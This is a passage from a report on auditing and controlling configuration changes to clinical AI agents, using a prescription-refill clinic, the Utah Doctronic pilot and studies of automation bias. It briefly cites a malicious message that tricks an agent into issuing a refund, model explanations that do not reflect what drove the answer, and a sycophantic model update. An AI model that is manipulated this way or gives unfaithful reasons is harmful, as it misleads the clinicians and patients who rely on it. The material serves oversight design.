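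Suppose the clinic's code blocks a blood thinner if the patient has had a stomach ulcer in the past 12 months. A doctor proposes to block it instead for anyone who has ever had a bleeding ulcer, because old bleeds can recur. A must-fire case would be a patient who bled five years ago. A must-not-fire case would be a patient with ordinary heartburn. For the must-abstain set, the doctor could use a note that mentions black stools with no known cause. The clinic then replays 2,000 past requests for blood thinners, with these invented results:

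| | New rule allows | New rule blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule allowed | 1,915 | 25 |
| Old rule blocked | 30 | 30 |

The edit reverses 55 decisions, although the total number of blocked requests falls only from 60 to 55. It newly blocks requests for 25 patients who have had a bleed in the past, as the doctor intended. It also newly allows requests for 30 patients, including some whose doctors found an ulcer last month that has not bled yet. Nobody meant to let these through, so the approver should refuse the edit. If the clinic instead blocks requests that meet either the old or the new condition, it keeps the doctor's improvement without allowing anything the old rule blocked, but the number of blocked requests rises to 85.

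The rule should return "unresolved" in the must-abstain cases and leave the decision to a person. ClinGuard sends administrative questions to a navigator (a staff member who coordinates care) and high-risk clinical questions to a credentialed clinician. It then adds their decisions to the cases used for calibration.

The replay can't reveal a dangerous combination that never occurred in the 2,000 requests, and people who overlook a case when writing a rule may overlook it again when writing the tests. ClinGuard hasn't run in live care, so nobody knows how many harmful edits this procedure would stop. Still, a list of newly allowed patients gives an approver much more to judge than the new wording alone.

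### What staff can edit in a human-review rule

A human-review rule has more settings than it first appears to:

| Setting | Example of an edit | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions | Skin creams no longer need review | A wrong dose of a strong steroid goes out unseen |
| Which role | A technician replaces the pharmacist | The reviewer may not recognise an interaction |
| Before or after | Review moves to the next morning | The patient may already have taken the drug |
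| Sample size | 10% of renewals instead of all | Most errors reach nobody |
| Time allowed | Two minutes instead of ten | The reviewer can't open the chart |
| What the reviewer sees | The agent's summary replaces the record | The reviewer can't see what the agent left out |
| If nobody answers | The request goes through after 24 hours | A busy weekend becomes an automatic approval |

The edit in the last row may be the most dangerous, because it has no effect until staff fall behind. Jarmak describes a related fault, in which the agent can still act after a reviewer records a rejection. The rejection has to be connected to the code that sends the prescription, and editing that connection also changes the rule.

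ClinGuard requires the safety and operations board to approve reassigning a type of exception to a different role, as it must approve a new threshold. This seems right, since a change of role can alter the outcome for every case that the role handles.

### How often reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly in 19.8% of cases and the most experienced in 45.5%.

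An explanation from the AI may not help clinicians much when the model is biased. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When clinicians also saw images showing what the model had relied on, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The difference between the two declines could be due to chance.

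Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had each taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who got correct advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who got advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%.

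*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to an agent's daily work. Twenty primary-care doctors reviewed supposedly AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors, and the doctors sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

None of these studies tested prescription renewals, and doctors may take more care with real patients. On the other hand, errors were far more common in the experiments than they should be in a working clinic, and it is hard to stay alert for rare errors. Reviewers do catch errors, but a clinic shouldn't assume they catch nearly all of them.

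The review procedure affects how to read agreement rates. In Utah, a second physician reviewed the Doctronic renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The second review could only raise this figure, because it left out the renewals that the first physician had found appropriate. Both physicians also relied on the information that the AI had gathered, so neither could easily notice a question it had failed to ask. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued in a joint letter that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

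### Green's study of 41 oversight policies

If reviewers are this unreliable, a rule that requires review may reassure people more than it protects them, as Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He compared 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting decisions made solely by machine, requiring that a person have discretion to overrule the algorithm, and requiring that the person's involvement be "meaningful". He argues that all three assume people can reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes, and that the evidence contradicts this assumption. He adds that the policies can do harm, because they make it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm and then blame the person who signed off.

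Green would require the institution to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed form of oversight works, and then to submit this justification to public review.

Later writers mostly accept his diagnosis but are more hopeful about repairing human oversight. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer can be effective if she has the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control, and the right intentions. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes designing oversight to allow for incompetent or badly motivated overseers, for example by having groups decide and by limiting overseers' terms. He also distinguishes oversight that is required before a decision can take effect from oversight that corrects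 a decision afterwards.

For a clinic, these positions are similar in practice because they all imply that it should test the claim that "a pharmacist reviews it." The reviewing physicians in Utah questioned about 9% of the AI's proposed renewals, so their review was more than a formality, though the second physician usually disagreed with them.

### The review rule in Utah

Utah's pilot with Doctronic shows how much can depend on a human-review rule. On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, writing that it had learned of the agreement with Doctronic only after it was made. The state refused the next day. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician reviewed every refill decision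 in phase one. This was a reasonable answer at the time, but the state can no longer rely on it once phase two begins.

Under the October 2025 contract, review is reduced after the first 250 patients and again after another 1,000. The contract also lists benchmarks for each phase, including agreement between the physicians and the AI, but sets no passing scores. The state's April letter added that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" in phase one before moving on, but it gave no numerical threshold either.

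The rule has since changed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says that the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The page gives no date or reason for the change. The change explains why Nonalgorithmic's account differs from the signed contract. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, also gives the figure per drug class.

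The new rule is mostly stricter. The contract's list of medicines uses at least nine classes. If these are the groups the rule refers to, physicians would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every class had moved to the next stage. The rule also fits Jarmak's advice to widen an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, without using evidence from another class.

But the groups may be too broad. The contract puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding. If the new rule treats that class as one group, 250 prescriptions that were mostly for aspirin could end advance review for all three drugs. The unit may also have changed from patients in the contract to prescriptions in the new rule, so a patient who takes three drugs from one group would count three times. Even if physicians found nothing wrong in 250 prescriptions,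 the true rate of unsafe renewals could plausibly be as high as 1.2%.

What happens after the step down is less clear. Dinsmore and Fierce Healthcare both describe a sample of about 10%, but the official list of changes includes only the new criteria for entering phase two and the removal of two drugs, butalbital and flecainide. Unless there has been another amendment, physicians should still review every phase-two renewal after it goes out. Pharmacists can send any renewal back to a physician, and in phase two they would be the last people who can do so before the patient takes the drug. The contract doesn't give them extra time for this.

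The director of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can amend Doctronic's safety protocol. But the protocol is part of an agreement that nobody may modify without a written document from both parties, so it is uncertain whether the director could loosen or tighten the review rule alone. Other clauses make tightening easier by requiring Doctronic to follow any further safeguards the Office prescribes and by letting the Office end the pilot at any time. The Office must also approve the move to phase two. The medical board has only an advisory role, although it now has a working group that meets the Office regularly.

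In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were still reviewing every refill and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare also found that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began. Doctronic reported fewer than 600 renewals completed by the AI through September, so at most two groups could have reached 250 by then. The contract's 12-month term ended in late October. The Office says any continuation requires a new decision, and it is unclear whether the Office has made one.

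Even in phase two, the state could truthfully say that a physician had approved every renewal, because the Office counts a refill as signed and approved if a physician does it directly or "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". A licensed physician's name would be on a prescription that the physician hadn't seen, so "approved" would mean something different in each phase. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. The Office answers that patients keep all their legal remedies and that companies must insure themselves, which may settle who pays.

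### When more review makes things worse

Adding human review can lower safety. The refill clinic's pharmacist has 20 hours a week to review 400 requests, or three minutes each. If she catches 90% of the 47 unsafe requests, she misses about five. The agent renews another three unsafe requests on its own, so about eight unsafe renewals reach patients.

After a complaint, the clinic adds a rule that she must also review 200 of the requests that the agent used to renew, including two of those three unsafe ones. Her hours stay the same, so she now has two minutes per request. If her catch rate falls to 75%, she misses about 12 of the 49 unsafe requests she reviews, and one more never reaches her. The number of unsafe requests that go uncaught rises from eight to 13, even though she reviews 50% more requests.

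These catch rates are invented, and a clinic that hired a second pharmacist would probably get the benefit it wanted. But the example shows why an impact assessment for a new review rule should include the reviewer's hours. If the reviewer has no more hours, the clinic can drop some low-risk reviews to make room for the new ones, but this loosens the review rules, so the clinic needs to test it separately.

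### When the written rule stays the same

Suppose another clinic's rule says that a pharmacist must review every escalated request before it goes out. She has had ten minutes for each. A manager then doubles the number of clinics she covers and makes other cuts to her schedule, which leaves her two minutes per request. Nobody edits the rule, and every request still goes out with her approval.

In ten minutes, she can open the chart, read the recent notes and look for a missing blood test, but in two she can only read the agent's summary and decide whether it sounds sensible. She is now reviewing the agent's writing instead of the patient's case, and has lost most of her access to independent information, which Sterz and colleagues consider one of the necessary conditions.

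The manager's new schedule should count as a configuration change because it changes how the pharmacist reviews the agent's work. The pharmacist's ordinary workload isn't a configuration change. Since the manager may never have heard of the agent's configuration, the clinic can write the minimum review time and the records the reviewer must open into the human-review rule. A schedule that allows only two minutes would then visibly contradict the rule.

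A minimum review time doesn't guarantee attention, since a reviewer can leave a request open for ten minutes and still approve it by habit. The clinic can test attention more directly by adding fictitious unsafe requests to the queue, with code that stops them from reaching a pharmacy. If the pharmacist catches 45 of 50 before the schedule changes and 33 of 50 afterwards, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The clinic should tell her that it runs these tests, which may make her more careful. It would be unfair to use the results against her, since the manager set the schedule.

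## What the record must hold for a review to explain behaviour

When a reviewer looks into an unsafe renewal, a change to the pharmacist's schedule may be only one of several recent edits. She has to identify the configuration in force when the renewal went out and show which part of it caused the unsafe renewal. Good records are enough to identify the configuration, but finding the cause usually takes an experiment.

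The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose is a dated log of releases, settings changes and approvals. They acknowledge that it establishes the order of events, not what caused them. In their hypothetical health system, an assistant called NoteAssist drafts visit notes. Suppose the health system keeps such a trail and its safety office is reviewing visits with late follow-ups. The office can look up which version and prompt template NoteAssist was using at each visit. The hospital's entries show when each unit started using that version and whether clinicians had to edit the drafts, and the vendor's entries show how often drafts left out a follow-up in testing. If most of the late cases came from one unit after a template change, the office could reasonably suspect the template, but the unit may also have lost two nurses that month, which could have caused the delays too.

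Reading a transcript of the agent's run has the same weakness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a transcript isn't enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it. Testing a suspected cause in the agent's history requires changing it and running the agent again. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that a malicious message tricks into paying a refund. The agent decides on the refund one step before issuing it, so a reviewer could easily blame the wrong step. Shah cites a 2025 benchmark on which language models that read transcripts identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time. Newer models may do better, but they would still be inferring the cause from the transcript without testing it.

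### The change record and the run record

The entries below are invented. On Monday the refill clinic told its agent to open fewer records, to save time. On Friday the agent renewed lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can harm a fetus, for a patient whose doctor had written in a note that she was pregnant. This is the change record for Monday's edit:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed | System prompt, with the full old and new text |
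| Reason | Runs are slow, so the agent should open only the records it needs |
| Test | 400 past requests on configuration A, with results for both prompts |
| Approver | The lead pharmacist, by name |
| Conditions | Someone checks 50 live renewals by Friday |
| Configuration before and after | A, then B |
| In force from | Monday, 09:20, for all requests |
| How to undo it | Restore the stored copy of A |

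For each approval, Ojewale and colleagues would record who decided, why, what the approval covers, any limits on it and the supporting documents. The same log would include waivers, which permit a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. A reviewer needs waivers at least as much as approvals, because a single skipped test may fully explain the behaviour under review. For a threshold, Wu and colleagues also keep the permitted range, the cases that clinicians judged and the reason for choosing that value.

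This is the run record for Friday's renewal:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request and time | Lisinopril renewal, Friday, 10:14 |
| Configuration | D |
| Model that answered | The main model, not the fallback |
| What the agent could see | The version of each chart entry, and a fingerprint of the full text |
| Tool calls and results | Opened the medication list and kidney test, but not the doctor's notes |
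| Proposal and score | Renew, 0.93 |
| Gate | Passed at a threshold of 0.80 |
| Human review | None before sending |
| Action | Sent to the pharmacy at 10:15 |

*Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar list for software that extracts data from medical records. For each run, the software would log the versions of the model, prompt, output format and reference documents, the model's settings, the inputs, the results of automatic checks and any corrections people made.

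ClinGuard's published record stores fingerprints of the patient data, the agent's proposal, the verdict and the final action, and identifies the exact build of the checking software. An auditor could use it to work out why ClinGuard approved or blocked a proposal. But its field lists don't include the agent's prompt or model snapshot, so the auditor might not be able to tell why the agent made the proposal. Wu and colleagues do require staff to record a new component version when they replace the model. A hospital that adopts ClinGuard should copy that version into every run record and do the same for the prompt.

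### One identifier for the whole configuration

The clinic can identify the whole configuration in each run record with a single fingerprint (a hash), which saves copying in every prompt, tool schema and rule. To compute it, the clinic hashes each part, lists the hashes in a fixed order and hashes the list. The letters A to D stand for such fingerprints here.

Each change record gives the identifier before and after the edit, and each run record gives the one in force. The reviewer looks up D, finds the change that produced it, and works back:

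| Configuration | In force from | Prompt | Model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The previous month | Old | Old | 0.90 |
| B | Monday, 09:20 | New | Old | 0.90 |
| C | Wednesday, 18:00 | New | New | 0.90 |
| D | Thursday, 14:05 | New | New | 0.80 |

A computed identifier changes whenever a listed part does, even if nobody writes a change record. A label such as "version 12" could also work, but only if everyone remembered to update it. The identifier covers only what the clinic can read, so it may not change when a provider changes its model.

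### Three changes in one week

The threshold change did not cause the unsafe renewal that went out a day later, on Friday. The agent's score in the run record was 0.93, which would also have passed at the earlier threshold of 0.90.

That leaves the prompt and the model. The reviewer plans to run the request many times with different combinations of the two, but first she has to recreate Friday morning's conditions. The software must stop the replayed agent from sending anything to a pharmacy, and the agent must have access to the chart as it stood at 10:14. Saved tool results aren't enough, because a replay with the old prompt may try to open the doctor's notes. The agent never opened them on Friday, so the run record has no copy. The clinic needs a way to retrieve the chart as of a given time.

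She also has to compare the replay with the original run, because replays can agree with one another and still differ from what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated agent environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one several times and continued from it. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final result of the task was the same either way, and no language model took part, so it is unclear how much such gaps matter for a real agent.

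The reviewer can check whether the record is complete by replaying all 200 of Friday's requests with configuration D. If the agent renewed 85% of them on the day and 84% in the replay, the results are close enough to continue. If it renewed only 70% in the replay, something is missing from the record.

Now she runs the lisinopril request 200 times with each pairing of prompt and model. The gate acts only after the agent has produced a score, so she can apply both thresholds to the same runs and get rates for all eight combinations from 800 runs:

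| Prompt | Model | Renewed at 0.90 | Renewed at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 1% | 2% |
| New | Old | 3% | 4% |
| Old | New | 2% | 4% |
| New | New | 38% | 42% |

At the 0.80 threshold, the new prompt alone adds 2 percentage points and the new model alone adds 2, but together they add 40. This is an interaction, meaning that the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate ones, here by 36 points with a margin of error of about eight. The run records suggest that this happened because the new model follows instructions more literally. When instructed to open only the records it needed, it usually skipped the doctor's notes, which the old model opened regardless of the prompt.

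The change records also show how this got through testing. Staff tested the new prompt with the old model. They had begun testing the new model the week before, on configuration A, which used the old prompt. Both tests passed, but nobody tested the new prompt with the new model. A test record should therefore name the configuration the test ran on.

### How to divide the blame

The clinic changed the prompt first, then the model, then the threshold. The rate rose from 1% to 3% with the prompt, to 38% with the model and to 42% with the threshold. How much of this 41-point rise is attributed to the model depends on the order of the changes. The model added 35 points in this order, but if the clinic had changed it first, it would have added 1 point and the prompt 36.

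Shah uses the Shapley value for the same problem among the steps of a single run. This game theory method averages each item's effect over every order in which the items could be added. Applied to the clinic's three changes, it assigns about 20 points to the prompt, 19 to the model and 2 to the threshold. In Shah's test on a simulated run that failed only if two steps both went wrong, it gave those steps nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. Nobody has validated the method on a clinical agent.

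The clinic may not need exact shares. Undoing either the prompt or the model change brings the rate down to 4%, and the prompt is easier to undo. But the old prompt has never been in force with the new model and the 0.80 threshold, so the clinic has to test that combination like any other new configuration. In the meantime, the reviewer can use the run records to list every renewal since Wednesday evening for which the agent didn't open the notes, and ask a pharmacist to check those patients first.

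With ten changes there would be 1,024 combinations. A reviewer could instead start with Friday's configuration and undo each change on its own, which takes ten sets of runs. This would have worked here, but it fails when either of two changes is enough to cause the problem, because undoing one leaves the other in place, so both look harmless. Shah's method samples a limited number of orders, which reduces the number of runs but makes the shares less precise.

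Interactions like this one occur in practice. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that the same model upgrade improved one coding agent more than twice as much as either of two others, a difference too large to put down to chance. OpenAI wrote that several changes in its April 2025 ChatGPT update had each looked beneficial but may together have made the model sycophantic. Anthropic found that its instruction to write less did harm in combination with other prompt changes.

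Anthropic's investigation also shows why the log should include temporary experiments. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce the fault that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. One of them, a change to how the product displayed that reasoning, hid the fault in most command-line sessions. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

### When one change record is missing

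Suppose someone deletes Monday's change record and the old prompt. The reviewer believes the new prompt was in use all along. She tests the two models and finds the rate rises from 4% to 42% at the 0.80 threshold. She concludes that the new model caused the renewal and advises the clinic to go back to the old model.

Her evidence is sound and her advice would work for a while. But the prompt would still tell the agent to open as few records as possible, and the unsafe renewals could return when the provider retires the old model. She can't find out that the new model is much safer with the old prompt. She also can't tell who asked for the prompt edit, why, or whether anyone tested it. If Wednesday's record had gone missing instead, she could have made the opposite mistake and blamed only the prompt.

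She could see from the run records that something had changed, because last week's runs have identifier A and Tuesday's have B, but no change record connects them. If the clinic also stored a fingerprint of each separate part, she could see that the prompt had changed, and narrow the time of the change to the few minutes between the last run with A and the first with B. If a colleague then found an old prompt in an email, she could compute its fingerprint to check whether it was the exact text used before the change. If it was, she could repeat the full experiment, but she still wouldn't know why the prompt was edited or who approved the edit.

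### What chained hashes reveal

A log can also expose deletions and edits. Each entry stores a fingerprint of the entire previous entry, including the fingerprint stored there. If someone deletes entry 41, entry 42 still contains entry 41's fingerprint, which doesn't match entry 40. If someone changes a word in entry 41, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 42.

But somebody with full control of the log could change entry 41 and recompute every fingerprint after it, and the chain would look intact. They could also cut off the most recent entries, since nothing later refers to them. ClinGuard's design therefore calls for regularly sending the latest fingerprint to a witness outside the team that runs the system. If anyone rewrote earlier entries, the chain would no longer match the witness's copy. If the clinic sends the fingerprint once a day, someone could still remove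 up to a day's entries unnoticed. Wu and colleagues also require storage that doesn't allow overwriting and a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff.

All of this takes little storage or computing time. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a chain of 100,000 entries took up 48.4 megabytes, and the software checked it in about two-thirds of a second. At one entry per request, the refill clinic would take almost two years to write that many entries.

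A chain can't show that an entry was true in the first place. If a manager writes that the clinic tested an edit on 400 cases and nobody ran the test, the chain faithfully preserves the false statement. The change record should link to the test's output so that a reviewer can check. When agents write entries about their own actions, the system also needs to verify independently which agent wrote each entry and protect the log from the agents, as Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) argue in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*

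A chain also cannot show that an entry was never written. The system in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) addresses this by writing the log entry before an edit can take effect. An edit that bypassed the system would still leave no entry, but it would change the configuration identifier in the run records.

### Auditable changes and reproducible behaviour

Akhtyamov simulated an agent that screens people and companies for a lender. When the rules for screening changed, software proposed edits to the agent's instructions and checks, and a gate tested each edit before it could take effect. The log kept the rejected edits as well as the accepted ones. One rejected edit would have removed 287 false alarms but turned 864 of 6,696 correct decisions into errors. A clinic should record rejected edits too, because somebody will probably propose the same ones again.

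The experiments produced 540 logs with 43,814 entries, and every log passed its check. The changes were therefore auditable, meaning that a reviewer could see each edit, the reason for it, its test result and its place in the sequence. Akhtyamov distinguishes this from reproducible behaviour, where the same configuration acts the same way again. The simulated agent's behaviour was also reproducible because it followed fixed rules and contained no language model. An agent that uses a model on a provider's servers can behave differently even though its log still passes the check, because the provider can change the model, a tool can return different data, or the documents that the agent searches can change. The study also tested only one rule change at a time, so it offers no evidence on a week like the refill clinic's.

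A clinic may also be able to reproduce an agent's behaviour but not audit the changes made to it. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers and keeps a copy of every configuration, it could replay Friday's request at any time, but the replay wouldn't show why the prompt changed or who approved it.

For reproducibility, Akhtyamov recommends pinned model versions and settings, saved tool responses, and a fixed set of test prompts that staff run regularly. Exact repetition may still be impossible. Shah notes that hosted models can answer identical requests differently even with randomness set to zero, partly because of how the provider groups requests for processing. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed did reproduce its answers exactly.

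If the provider changes the model without notice on Saturday and the reviewer starts work on Monday, she can still find out which configuration the clinic had approved, who approved it and what the tests found. But her replays would run on a different model, so they could no longer show what caused Friday's renewal.

### The agent's own explanation

The agent's own reasons may not fully explain why it renewed the drug, although asking for them, or reading those it gave at the time, would be much easier. Suppose it wrote on Friday, "No reason to withhold this drug in the records reviewed." That statement was true, but only because the agent hadn't reviewed the note about the pregnancy.

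A model's stated reasons may also have little to do with its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites Turpin and colleagues, who steered models' answers with cues that the models' explanations never mentioned. The paper argues that an explanation can be complete and correct without having caused the answer, so testing whether it did requires changing something and seeing whether the answer changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Their explanations were often less faithful to what had driven the answer when the answer was correct than when it was wrong, so a reviewer can't assume that an agent with a good record also gives reliable reasons.

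The clinic should still save the agent's stated reasons, because they can suggest what to test. If the agent writes "in the records reviewed", for example, a reviewer should check which records it opened. But the log of tool calls is much better evidence than the stated reasons, provided the software around the model writes the log, not the model.

### Storing patient data

Run records take up little space. If each request involves about 100 kilobytes of text, the refill clinic would store about 5 gigabytes a year. A health system with a thousand times as many requests would need about 5 terabytes a year, which is still affordable.

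Privacy is a more serious objection. A full run record copies part of the patient's chart, and more people may have access to it than to the chart itself. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal information in logs to a minimum, preferring metadata to raw text, and logging who looks at the records. The main log could, for example, hold a fingerprint of the text and a pointer to a separate store with stricter access. Fingerprints of short values need a secret key mixed in. There are only a few hundred plausible creatinine results, so without the key someone could compute the fingerprint of each one and find the match.

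A reviewer can't replay a decision from a fingerprint alone, however. The best compromise is probably to store references to the exact versions of the chart entries that the agent read, because the clinic has to keep the chart anyway. The reviewer can rebuild the context from those entries and check it against the fingerprint. This fails if the record system overwrites old versions or if some of the text came from elsewhere, such as the patient's answers to the agent's questions. The clinic has to save that text separately and decide how long to keep it. If it deletes the text after 90 days, it can't replay a renewal that turns out a year later to have caused harm. Keeping patient text outside the chain at least lets the clinic delete it without breaking the chain.

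The records also contain information about staff, including how long the pharmacist spent on each request and how often she agreed with the agent. A reviewer may need these figures to judge whether human review was working. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs shouldn't become a way to justify surveillance of workers, so the clinic should decide in advance who can see them and for what purpose.

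## How much control each kind of change needs

Software can write most of a change record automatically, so recording an edit takes very little work. Testing the edit takes more work, and approval takes time. The refill clinic therefore needs several levels of control and a rule for choosing between them.

### Five levels of control

| Level | What happens before the edit takes effect | Example for the refill agent |
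|---|---|---|
| Log only | Software writes the change record | Someone moves the prompt file to another folder, and its fingerprint stays the same |
| Automated test | The edit passes a fixed set of cases | Someone corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt |
| Peer review | A colleague reads the edit and the test results | Someone rewords the laboratory tool's description |
| Clinical committee | Clinicians and the agent's owner approve the edit | The clinic adopts a new model or lowers the threshold |
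| Regulator | An outside authority approves the edit | A device maker goes beyond what the authority has cleared |

Each level normally includes the ones above it in the table, so an edit that reaches the committee comes with test results. The committee could be two people who answer messages the same day, as long as neither wrote the edit and one is a clinician with the authority to accept the risk.

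Few edits should need only a log entry. Moving the prompt file is one of them, because the fingerprint proves that the model still receives the same text. Without that kind of proof, staff should run the test.

### Amazon's three tiers

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes to agents into three risk tiers. Minor adjustments to prompt wording and logging are low risk and need only automated tests. New tool integrations, structural changes to a prompt and adjustments to model settings also need peer review. Greater autonomy, new categories of tool, a different model and edited guardrails are high risk and need approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner.

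The tests run first, so approvers spend no time on edits that fail them. AWS also warns that people bypass an approval process that treats every change alike.

The bottom tier is the weak point because it is for edits that "can't materially alter agent behavior", and staff often can't identify those edits by reading them. Johnson and Naimi's one-sentence addition may have raised an agent's score, and nobody could have ruled out an effect just by reading it. Amazon's automated tests might catch a harmful sentence, but if they miss it, no person has to review it.

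A clinic could use automated tests to decide which wording edits need peer review. It would test every edit and send it to peer review if it changed more decisions than rerunning the old prompt does, or if it produced a new unsafe renewal of a high-risk drug. A person should read any edit to a sentence about doses, stopping or escalation, even if every test passes.

The scheme suits a clinic poorly in two other ways. Logging adjustments don't change what the agent does, but if someone stops saving tool results to cut costs, a later reviewer won't be able to explain a renewal. The person who investigates incidents should approve any edit that removes something from the run record. The tiers also have no obvious place for changes to what the agent can see, such as cutting the look-back period from 24 months to six, which hid a patient's failing kidneys in the earlier example.

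A 2026 framework for banks is stricter than Amazon's scheme. It requires banks to validate every prompt edit and to suspend the agent when the provider changes the model. If validation can be automatic, the two schemes treat wording changes almost the same way, because Amazon's lowest tier also requires a test. At Hyperscribe's prices, a clinic could afford to test every edit.

Suspending the agent is a bigger step. In the hourly checks of model endpoints described earlier, suspected changes averaged less than one per endpoint per year. A clinic could tolerate that many suspensions if each lasted a few hours, but if each lasted a week, the pharmacist would have to review all 1,000 requests by hand. A reasonable compromise is to send her only the requests for high-risk drugs until the agent passes its tests on the changed model.

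### Edits that fall into two categories

When an edit belongs to two categories, the stricter level of control should apply. For example, someone might edit the system prompt to change "stop if the blood test is missing" to "warn the patient if the blood test is missing". A prompt update might need only an automated test, but this one also loosens a safety rule, so it goes to the committee.

Without this rule, people would tend to choose the easier label, perhaps without noticing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) raises a similar concern about regulation, that companies may design around the boundary instead of the risk if a small difference in how they describe a device leads to a much larger burden. Any scheme with levels has boundaries, but a clinic can reduce the incentive to choose the easier label by moving an edit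 to a stricter level when its test results look bad, whatever its label.

Splitting an edit into smaller ones can also bypass the rule. Five changes of 0.02 would lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, but each might look too small to send to the committee. The clinic should therefore compare each proposal with the last configuration the committee approved, not with the current settings.

The clinic should classify the lines that changed rather than the whole file. If it classified whole files, the stricter level would always apply, because so much of a clinical agent's prompt relates to safety. Rewording the greeting at the top of a prompt doesn't edit the safety rule at the bottom, but the test still has to cover both because the model processes them together.

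### The cost of waiting

A delay can harm patients too. Suppose a proposed fix would cut the refill agent's unsafe renewals from three a week to one. One in ten similar edits is faulty, and a faulty one adds ten unsafe renewals a week until somebody notices. The committee meets in two weeks and would catch any fault.

If the clinic waits, there is a 90% chance that four unsafe renewals will go through that the fix would have prevented, an average of 3.6. If it releases the fix today, there is a 10% chance that the fix will add ten unsafe renewals a week. If staff would take two weeks to notice, the average is two added renewals, so the clinic should release the fix now. If they would take eight weeks, the average is eight, so the clinic should wait.

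These numbers are invented, but they show why the level of control should depend on how bad a mistake could be and how quickly someone would notice it. Better monitoring therefore lets a clinic approve some edits faster.

AWS recommends a time limit for approvals, so that a change doesn't wait for days because an approver is away. When the limit passes, a low-risk change can go ahead automatically and a higher-risk one goes to a backup approver. A clinic should send every overdue change to a backup approver, because a change that needed a clinician's judgement still needs it after the limit passes.

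### Emergency fixes

Some changes can't wait even a day for review. Suppose the on-call pharmacist learns at 22:00 on a Saturday that the refill agent has been renewing a recalled drug. She should block the drug at once, record the edit as she makes it, and leave the review until Monday. The record can be short: what she changed, when, why, and which configuration was in force before.

This permission should cover only actions that restrict the agent, such as blocking a drug, sending requests to a person or switching the agent off, and, with more care, a return to an earlier configuration. AWS makes automatic rollback the default when quality falls below a set level after a release, and advises testing the procedure every quarter. For a clinical agent, rolling back can remove a safety fix that came in the same release, or call a model the provider has retired. The clinic should decide beforehand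 which old configurations are still safe to restore.

Emergency edits often become permanent because nobody returns to them, so it makes sense to give each one an expiry date. The clinic also has to decide what happens on that date. If the block on the recalled drug expired, the agent would start renewing prescriptions for the drug again, so those requests should keep going to the pharmacist until someone completes the review.

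That review should check whether the fix worked, whether it harmed anyone (for example, by leaving patients without medicine) and whether the situation was really an emergency. If a third of a clinic's edits are emergencies, either the agent has serious problems or the ordinary process is too slow.

### Who judges the test

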